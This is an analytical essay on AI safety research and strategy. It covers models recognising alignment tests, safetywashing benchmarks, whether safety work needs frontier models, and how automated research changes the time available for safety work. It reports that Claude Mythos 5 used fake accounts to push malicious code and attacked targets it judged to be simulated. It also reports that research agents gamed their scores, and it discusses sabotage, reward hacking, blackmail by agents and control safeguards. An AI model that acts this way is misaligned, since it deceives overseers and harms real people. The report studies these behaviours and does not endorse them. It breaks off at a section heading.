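More time would not stop models from recognising tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in 2025. The problem had grown by December 2026. In a result published with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

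A good test result is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose testers run 1,000 independent scenarios and see no misbehaviour. If the model behaves as it would in real use, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. If it suspects a test in 960 of the scenarios, only the other 40 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and the upper limit rises to 3 in 40, or 7.5%. Even those 40 may be misleading, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

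The 96% figure does not show that suspecting a test changed what Mythos 5.2 did. A model might behave well whether or not it suspects a test, or it might suspect one during real work too. In either case, its test results would be more representative than they look. Researchers have to change the model's suspicion and see whether its behaviour changes, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

In July 2026, during one of the institute's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

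Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the July test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less often. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a reason to discount good behaviour, but the investigators advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

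Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### The safetywashing study of 2024

Even when a model suspects nothing, a better safety score may only reflect greater general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that word for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They checked how easily the benchmarks of the time allowed it:

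1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark so that its scores have the same average and spread.
2. Find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Each model's value on this combination is its capability score. It accounted for about 71% of all the variation between models.
3. Rank the models by capability score, and again by their score on a safety benchmark, with the safest first.
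4. Compute the rank correlation, which is 100% if the two orders are identical, around 0% if they are unrelated, and −100% if one reverses the other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
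| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5%. The correlations in the first five rows are higher, so those benchmarks worked much like additional capability tests on these models. QuALITY and GPQA are in the table because researchers used them to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. More capable models did better on tests of ethical knowledge but were also more sycophantic.

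A company could therefore train a larger model, do no extra safety work, and report better scores for truthfulness and ethics. To show that safety caught up during a consolidation phase, researchers need to compare models of similar capability. Some results from earlier periods meet this standard, including the comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 at equal size and the UK institute's finding that resistance to misuse hardly varies with capability.

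The study's correlations describe chat models from 2024 and may differ for today's agents. Users still benefit when a model becomes more truthful, even if the improvement comes from greater capability rather than safety research. Ren and colleagues add that a benchmark can have a low correlation with capability and still measure nothing useful.

### Dates for the three tests

Lags for dangerous-capability tests are measured from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and all other lags from the announcement of o1 in September 2024. Partial successes count. The last column shows whether the method has kept up since.

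| Method | Existence | Independent testing | Use in decisions about frontier models | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | March 2023, on GPT-4 (lag of 4 months) | Partly passed from November 2023, when the UK government began its own testing (12 months) | September 2023, when Anthropic tied them to safeguards (10 months) | Models have outgrown some of them, including Anthropic's earlier tests for automated AI research |
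| METR's time horizon | March 2025 (6 months) | November 2026 for the trend (2 years 2 months); not passed for individual horizons | August 2025, in METR's assessment of GPT-5 (11 months) | Extended in November 2026, with mostly estimated human times |
| Tests of misaligned behaviour | September 2024, on o1-preview (no lag) | Not clearly passed | September 2025 at the latest, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1 year) | Good results are weaker evidence because models often suspect a test |

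## Safety research done without the newest models

Testing for dangerous capabilities requires new models almost by definition, since an old model reveals little about what its successor can do. If all safety research needed new models, more time between capability jumps would achieve little, because researchers would soon run out of things to learn from the models they had. Alignment research from before 2020, when no general-purpose models existed, can help show whether it does. So can a 2026 study that scored 477 safety papers and blog posts by how much they depended on frontier models.

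### Belrose's argument about research before 2020

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, Nora Belrose argued that alignment research had already been through something like a pause. Researchers improve a method by trying it and correcting what goes wrong, but before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to try their methods on. In Belrose's account, they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and the occasional toy experiment.

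Belrose gave three main examples of poor results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a leading centre of theoretical work, had admitted failure. Stuart Russell's research on assistance games, which began in 2016, had turned out to be mostly irrelevant to modern neural networks. Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* had aged badly. Belrose thought some of this work might have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, and expected the same in another pause, because nobody would have the evidence to refute plausible but false theories.

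Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises the debate, including a reply from Daniel Filan, who defended parts of *Superintelligence* as correct and thought the book had roughly anticipated where alignment research would go. Astral Codex Ten thinks Bostrom's book contained some useful theory, but that most of its practical speculations now seem outdated.

The period was only loosely a "pause". Researchers had no general-purpose models, but they did have image classifiers and game-playing programs, and in those years they developed adversarial training and found the first curve detectors. A pause today would also leave researchers with far better models than they had in 2019. Belrose replied that GPT-4 was already so well aligned that it was hard to imagine much improvement. That claim has not held up well, since researchers later learned a lot about sycophancy and sparse autoencoders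 from models no more capable than GPT-4.

### MIRI's failed project

MIRI, a non-profit founded in 2000, focused from 2013 on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and to reason about a world it is part of. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a new, largely unpublished programme. MIRI aimed to find a basis for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

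Belrose was referring to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), in which Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. The admission applied only to that project, and MIRI continued other research, including work on a theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses about the world is exactly right.

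A lack of systems to test probably wasn't why the project failed either, since neural networks were available in 2017 and MIRI deliberately chose to avoid them. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Some of the staff still hoped to rescue the project, but it stopped partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon Soares thought very advanced AI might arrive. That concern about time is an argument for slower capability progress.

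Belrose's explanation could still be partly right. If MIRI's researchers had been able to experiment with something like GPT-4 in 2017, they might not have bet on an alternative to gradient descent.

Opinions inside MIRI differ about how much its theoretical work achieved. One MIRI employee, speaking personally in a discussion of the organisation's 2025 fundraiser, called the agent foundations work a clear success for its time, because many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency. The same employee said a later research push had produced essentially nothing.

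The arrival of large models did not make MIRI more optimistic. In January 2024, MIRI wrote that alignment research had made little progress relative to what was needed, and that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research. MIRI still judged alignment research inadequate after four years with large language models, so its low opinion of the earlier work is weak evidence that a lack of better models had held that work back.

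### Assistance games

An assistance game is a way to describe an AI system that tries to help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues formalised the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The person and the assistant act in the same world and share one reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Together they try to maximise

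$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} R(s_t,\, a^H_t,\, a^R_t;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and the two a's are the actions of the human (H) and the assistant (R). The number γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Only the human knows the goal, θ, so the assistant has to infer it from what the human does.

Suppose an assistant thinks a user is equally likely to want either of two files deleted. It gets a reward of 10 for deleting the right file and −10 for deleting the wrong one, so guessing has an expected value of 0. If asking the user reveals the answer and reduces the reward by 1, asking is worth 9 and is the best strategy. The assistant gains nothing by deceiving the user, because its reward depends on what the user really wants. In RLHF, by contrast, an assistant can earn reward by fooling the people who rate its answers.

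For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that earlier work mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds where the task might be to collect lemons or gemstones. Keeping track of many possible goals takes an enormous amount of computation. The assistant also needs a model of how people behave, and with a poor model it would misread them.

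Laidlaw and colleagues scaled the method to a building game based on Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. Their method trains a network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards, and uses these predictions to plan ahead. A simulated person working alone completed 70.8% of a house in 200 building actions. When the new assistant helped, the two completed 79.8% of the house, and the person used 158 building actions. The assistant also reduced the work for real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

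The planning part builds on AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, so researchers had one of the main components long before chat models arrived. The mathematics and engineering of large games seem to have limited progress more than lack of access to frontier models did.

That bottleneck remains. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the games exactly, but only when a single step is enough to resolve the assistant's uncertainty, and it describes general planning as still too slow to do while the assistant is running. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game, but also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible reward in the long run.

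Assistance games were more promising than they seemed in 2023, though Belrose was right that they had little practical influence on chat models. Laidlaw and colleagues describe RLHF as the dominant approach and only sketch how assistance games might replace it.

### A list of problems from 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, took a more practical approach than MIRI. They listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning:

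- **Side effects:** a system damages something that its objective does not mention.
- **Reward hacking:** a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.
- **Scalable supervision:** checking the system's work properly is too expensive to do often.
- **Safe exploration:** a system does harm while it tries things out.
- **Distributional shift:** a system meets situations unlike those in its training.

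*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a safety problem using an imaginary cleaning robot, which must not put its mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting with faster ways to mop.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is evidence against the claim that early safety research went astray. The 2016 paper described reward hacking, which is now one of the most common faults of AI agents, and scalable supervision, the problem that weak-to-strong training tries to solve. At the time, no language model could do the job of a programmer or a research assistant. Describing reward hacking that early did not stop frontier models from cheating in 2026, however. Researchers could identify the problem from simple systems and a thought experiment, but they still had to work out how it appears in agents and which kinds of training reduce it.

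### Learning from human preferences in 2017

The best counterexample to Belrose came a year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write down a good reward. A person may not be able to program a simulated robot to do a backflip, or even control its body to demonstrate one, but can easily see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

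The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, ran three processes at the same time:

1. An agent acts in a game or simulation and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, but its reward comes from a neural network that predicts what people like.
2. A program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't be compared.
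3. The reward network trains on these choices, and the agent starts using the improved rewards.

The reward network gives every moment of a clip a score, r̂. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\left(\sum_{\text{clip 1}} \hat r - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} \hat r\right)$$

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability, as it later did for whole answers in InstructGPT's training. If clip 1 scores 2 points more in total, the probability is 88%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 88% + 5% ≈ 84%. Without this correction, the network would treat careless mistakes as strong evidence about what people want.

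To save people's time, the team trained several reward networks and mostly asked about the clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. On some tasks, though, choosing clips at random worked better.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | As good or better on some games, worse on others |
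| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

The tasks in the first two rows test whether the method can replace a known reward. Most of the feedback on them came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The last three tasks had no existing reward, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

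People compared clips from less than 1% of the agent's experience, which made the method affordable. A day of computing for one Atari game cost about $25, and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. In one game, Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

The experiments also gave early warning of a problem that still affects RLHF. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated them, agents sometimes learned strange behaviour that the reward network scored highly. In the table-tennis game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies were extremely long. Five years later, Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of overoptimisation in language models.

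"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" appeared in June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper, and used human comparisons to train small game-playing networks. In 2020, a team that included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei used the method to train language models to write summaries. InstructGPT followed in 2022, and ChatGPT came after it. The method has since been applied to the largest language models.

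### How much of Belrose's argument survives

The 2017 experiment rules out the strong version of Belrose's argument. Belrose cites RLHF as evidence that alignment research has made a lot of progress recently, but the core of the method dates from the supposed pause and came from the kind of toy experiment that Belrose dismisses. Some of the theory helped too. Christiano and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as part of their motivation, and they describe their method as a special case of the 2016 framework for assistance games, one in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

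A weaker version of this claim fits the record better. Christiano and colleagues succeeded by running experiments with learning algorithms that were close to the best of their time. Theory without experiments did much worse. RLHF also became valuable only once capable language models existed, and researchers needed those models to discover that it can make an assistant sycophantic. The one toy experiment that mattered is easy to identify now, but in 2017 nobody could be sure that learning from comparisons would matter more than, say, safe exploration.

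Safety research before 2020 shows the problem with having nothing to test, but it doesn't show that researchers need the newest models. Research from the years when both frontier and weaker models were available is better evidence of whether they do.

### Scoring 477 safety papers and posts

A study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 did this for 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. Its author took them from three yearly reviews of technical AI safety and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge whether each one's central result depended on frontier models. The model could not score 44 of them. The other 477 received a score from 1 to 4:

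| Score | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result does not depend on experiments with AI models | Proofs about when reward hacking is possible | 12.4% |
| 2 | Weaker or older models were enough | A defence against unforeseen attacks, tested on an image classifier and a small Llama 2 model | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but the main result also held for weaker ones | A study of blackmail by AI agents, which open models also committed | 32.9% |
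| 4 | The result required a frontier model | OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment | 2.7% |

The first two rows add up to 64.4%, so nearly two-thirds of the research needed no frontier model. The classifier gave only 13 contributions a 4, a score that required both the use of a frontier model and evidence that a weaker one would not have worked.

Even a score of 4 may reflect only a temporary need for the newest models. OpenAI could demonstrate deliberative alignment in December 2024 because it had o1, one of very few reasoning models at the time. Four months later, outside researchers applied the idea to open models with the help of DeepSeek's R1. They needed a reasoning model, but not necessarily the newest one.

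More highly cited papers relied more on strong models. Among the 96 scored papers in the study's top quarter by citations per year, 44.8% scored 1 or 2, 47.9% scored 3 and 7.3% scored 4. Only seven papers scored 4, so labeling two papers differently could change that share to about 5% or 9%. Citations are also a poor measure of importance, since a paper about a famous new model may attract attention just because the model is famous.

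The differences between subfields were larger:

| Subfield | Dependence on frontier models |
|---|---|
| Theory and agent foundations | None of the 43 papers scored above 2 |
| Interpretability | 86.5% of 104 papers scored 1 or 2 |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 62.5% scored 3, the only subfield where this was the majority |
| Control and monitoring | 8.9% scored 4, the highest share in any subfield |

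Control research develops safeguards meant to keep a model from causing harm even if it tries to, such as having a second model check its work. These safeguards are hard to evaluate on a model too weak to get around them. By contrast, a circuit in a small network can be worth understanding in its own right.

The low scores for interpretability research may understate its need for frontier models. Researchers found induction heads in toy models and tested sparse autoencoders on open models, but the clearest use of interpretability in a release assessment required access to the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scale is close to the existence test because it measures whether someone could have obtained a result without a frontier model. The use test always involves frontier models because it concerns decisions about them.

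The share of work that scored 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, probably because capable chat models had given researchers something new to study. That share then stayed roughly level. The share that scored 4 fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, even though frontier models improved a great deal.

### How far to trust the scores

The study's author checked ten of the labels by hand and gave the same score as the model on five. The other five differed by one point, and the model's score was higher in four of them. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about whether stronger models materially helped, and the 32.9% is probably too high. None of the ten scored 4, so nobody has checked the labels for the category that matters most. When the author rewrote the instructions to favour frontier dependence and ran them on 100 papers, 5% scored 4. Frontier dependence looks rare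 under either set of instructions, provided the model can recognise it.

Missing research is harder to correct for. The study could not include unpublished work inside AI companies, where research probably depends on the newest models most often. Outside researchers also tend to choose questions they can answer with the models they have. Most would never have started a project that needed a model only one company had, so such projects would not appear in the data.

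What counts as "frontier" also changes over time. A model behind the frontier in 2025 can do things that no model could do in 2022, so a paper with a score of 2 may still depend heavily on recent capability progress. The study shows that researchers seldom needed the best model available at the time, but it does not estimate what would have happened if new models had stopped arriving. Researchers might eventually have run out of useful questions about the existing ones.

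Relying on older models seems a fairly small worry for a consolidation phase of a few years. Researchers found important things in GPT-2 more than three years after its release, and Cammarata was still correcting the interpretation of a 2014 image classifier in 2026. The risk is greater for evaluation and control, because a new model can behave in ways researchers have never seen.

### What the evidence does to the claims of Anthropic, Altman and Yudkowsky

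Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research has to use frontier models, and gives this as a major reason the company exists. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some methods, such as Constitutional AI, work only on large models. Researchers need to know how safety methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be dangerous, people will need evidence from those models to prove it. Anthropic adds that access through a public interface is not enough, because researchers need the model itself to run interpretability and training experiments.

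This is too strong as a claim about safety research in general. Even among papers with at least one contributor from a frontier company, 47.3% scored 1 or 2 and only 6.1% scored 4. Anthropic's plans in 2023 included training dangerous traits into small models to study those traits safely. But the study counts every paper equally, and the few that depend on frontier models may deal with the most serious problems. There is also a good case for access to the model itself, as the Sonnet 4.5 audit showed.

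In *The Checklist* (2024), Anthropic's Sam Bowman wrote that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology, and that it would lose most of its opportunity to contribute if it missed a major change in methods. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. The argument may hold for Anthropic, which can also influence how a frontier model is trained and released, but it is a much weaker reason to think that everyone else's research would stall without new models.

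In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), chief executive Sam Altman called the separation of safety from capabilities a "false dichotomy" and said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. The citation data give this some support, since highly cited papers more often benefited from strong models. But OpenAI helped to develop RLHF, its most influential alignment method, on Atari games and simulated robots. Altman also wrote that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress, but neither the citation data nor the history of RLHF measures that ratio.

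In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that capabilities were running "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment. The LessWrong study treats this as part of the view, opposed to Anthropic's, that safety research gains little from capability progress. But the passage is about the size of the gap, and someone could accept it and still believe that alignment researchers need the best models available. The study suggests that there may be a backlog of useful research that needs time more than it needs better models. The scores are consistent with that, but they cover only completed work, so they can't show how large the backlog is or whether finishing it would close the gap.

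## Automated research and the time available for safety work

If a backlog of useful safety research exists, AI agents may work through it faster than people can. But the same agents speed up capability research, which could make the next jump come sooner. Safety work could end up with more or less usable time, depending on which kind of research AI speeds up more.

### Shorter windows and more work per month

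Suppose a consolidation phase would last 18 months at the old pace and ends once developers have done a fixed amount of capability research. If AI makes that research four times as fast, the phase lasts 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 months. If AI also makes safety research twice as fast, safety researchers get through 4.5 × 2 = 9 months of work at the old pace. They work faster than before but achieve half as much before the next jump. In general,

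$$W = T \times \frac{s}{c}$$

where T is the original length of the phase, s is the speed-up of safety research, c is the speed-up of capability research, and W is the safety work that fits into the phase, in months at the old pace.

| Capability research | Safety research | Length of the phase | Safety work done, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Old pace | 18 months | 18 months |
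| 4 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| 4 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 9 months | 27 months |

Safety gains only if s is larger than c.

Both numbers are usually much smaller than the speed of the AI tools suggests, because some steps still run at human pace. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast, the total speed-up is

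$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

If AI makes 60% of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 2.2 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2). Even if AI did that 60% instantly, the overall speedup would only rise to 2.5. The steps that AI can't do would then fill most of the researchers' time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly predicts that the least automatable tasks will become the main bottlenecks inside the company.

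This limit most affects the later tests of catching up. Researchers published direct preference optimisation six months after ChatGPT's release, and Meta used it in Llama 3.1 14 months after that. If AI had cut the time to publication to a tenth but left the time from publication to use unchanged, the total lag would have fallen from 20 months to 14.6.

Human steps may be a less strict limit than the formula implies. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's figure that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half of their time and their other work were a strict bottleneck, they could have used at most twice as much code. Either the extra code is worth less, or researchers can replace some of their other work with code, for instance by quickly testing many ideas instead of thinking longer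 about which to test.

If coding is half of a researcher's job and can partly substitute for the other half, a common economic model implies that eight times as much code makes the researcher √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive. All the models in the note showed productivity more than doubling, provided the new code is as good as the old. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI

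The best outside estimate of c comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are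 less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The reasons behind the estimate are hard to check because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

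The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. Cotra estimates it in three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
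2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Easy improvements run out sooner when research is faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour over time. Cotra's rough guess for today is tenfold.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, close to Cotra's guess. Such reports deserve some caution. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a February update, METR (2026) considered it likely that AI tools had become more useful since then, but its newer data were only very weak evidence of how much. This was partly because METR had cut participants' pay from $150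 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and partly because it is hard to time somebody who runs several agents at once.

OpenAI's latest figures, published on 18 November, cover individual tasks. Without human intervention, its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. But the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

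People still supplied much of the judgement. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed a person to intervene at least once, and that very little of its agents' output was planning. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that the study sampled, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

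Another OpenAI dataset suggests that pre-training progress has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) compare 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 by their log-perplexity on unseen text from OpenAI's own codebase. Log-perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The steep part of the trend covers less than a year, and the change does not mean that capability grew seven times as fast, but it does make it less likely that Anthropic is a special case.

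### Trials of automated alignment research

AI systems have also done alignment research, with mixed results. In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. As in OpenAI's earlier work, the score was the share of the performance gap recovered. The trial went as follows:

1. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising known methods. The teacher was an open Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was another with 4 billion. They reached a score of 0.23 on a set of chat data.
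2. The company then set up nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction, a forum shared with the other copies and access to a server that scored its attempts.
3. The agents worked on their own for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97.

Anthropic puts the cost of the agents' 800 hours of work at about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison with two people favours the agents somewhat, because two people working eight hours a day for a week put in only about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. Even so, few research groups could buy 800 hours of skilled human work for that price, or finish it in five days.

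The agents also gamed the task in ways the researchers had not anticipated, according to Anthropic's technical write-up. The Decoder reported that the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the result in production. The method therefore passed the existence test on small models within days but didn't transfer to the kind of model that matters for the use test.

A later trial was more encouraging on this point. Anthropic's agents searched for ways to make a small open model less deceptive, and their best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers. It also held up in a separate audit that used longer conversations and worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The larger model still had only 9 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

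Agents could make progress in these trials because a program could score each attempt. Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical for problems of this kind, and that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving to the design of evaluations. Agents have to be able to improve on the metrics without merely fitting the test. AI is not yet much help with designing evaluations, since METR's staff have not found a model-designed one useful.

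### Which research is easier to automate

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026) forecasts which areas of AI research will be the first to become ten times as fast. It rates five safety areas and five capability areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining the author's ratings with those of three AI models. A higher rating means the factor makes automation easier. The table averages the ratings within each group.

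| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
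| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.5 |

Automation speeds up capability research more than safety research, mainly because success in capability research is easier to measure. Researchers can check directly whether a training method lowers the loss, but a model that behaves better in a safety test may only have recognised the test. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also expect safety research to be harder to accelerate for this reason.

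Faster research brings more errors to find, even in mathematics, where checking is easiest. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The record of defences for image classifiers suggests that a comparable mistake in a safety method might go unnoticed for much longer.

The ratings for sabotage reflect the further worry that a misaligned model doing safety research might hold back its best ideas or report a method as safe when it isn't. In capability research, poor work would usually show up in the benchmarks. The author gave sabotage a low weight, and removing it does not change the ranking. Untrustworthy agents could also do harm without sabotage. The agents in Anthropic's trial gamed their scores without any known plan to undermine the research, and a company that relies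 on a safety result produced by gaming is worse off than if it had no result.

Companies decide how to use the extra labour from automated research. Chan and colleagues note that if automation frees up researchers' time, they could spend it on oversight or on advancing capabilities. OpenAI says it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace. It also argues that an automated AI researcher can be an automated alignment researcher, but this is true only to the extent that a company assigns it to alignment work.

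The main factor in safety's favour is that safety research often needs less computing power. Testing a new pre-training method convincingly can take a large training run, but many safety experiments need only a small open model, and theory needs hardly any computing power. Extra labour therefore helps safety research more than capabilities research. Under Cotra's assumptions, ten times as much labour makes research √10 ≈ 3.2 times as fast if labour and compute are equally important, and about 6.3 times as fast if labour has a weight of 80%.

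AI already does some of the repetitive work in interpretability and evaluation, such as describing neurons and reading test records. Chan and colleagues add that agents leave detailed logs, which makes their work easier to audit than human work. They also say that AI can monitor agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable for human staff. But agents also produce more code and experiments to check, and people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

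A commenter thinks the forecast underrates safety research because many areas of alignment research can still make progress through short tasks as models improve. Capability research has to keep measuring capability, and once models can do week-long tasks, each proper test takes a long time. METR's difficulty in measuring recent models fits this argument. The advantage is greater for some safety fields than others, since tests of dangerous capabilities face the same delay.

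The weight on computing power would have to more than double to reverse the forecast's overall ranking. However, three safety areas, tests of dangerous capabilities (5.9), AI control (5.8) and interpretability (5.5), score slightly higher than improvements to pre-training algorithms (5.4), the area most likely to produce a successor to the transformer. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.0. The author spent only about a week on the forecast and is quite uncertain about the weights. OpenAI's data on pre-training suggest that progress there can speed up more than its low rating implies.

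### How racing affects each generation's safety work

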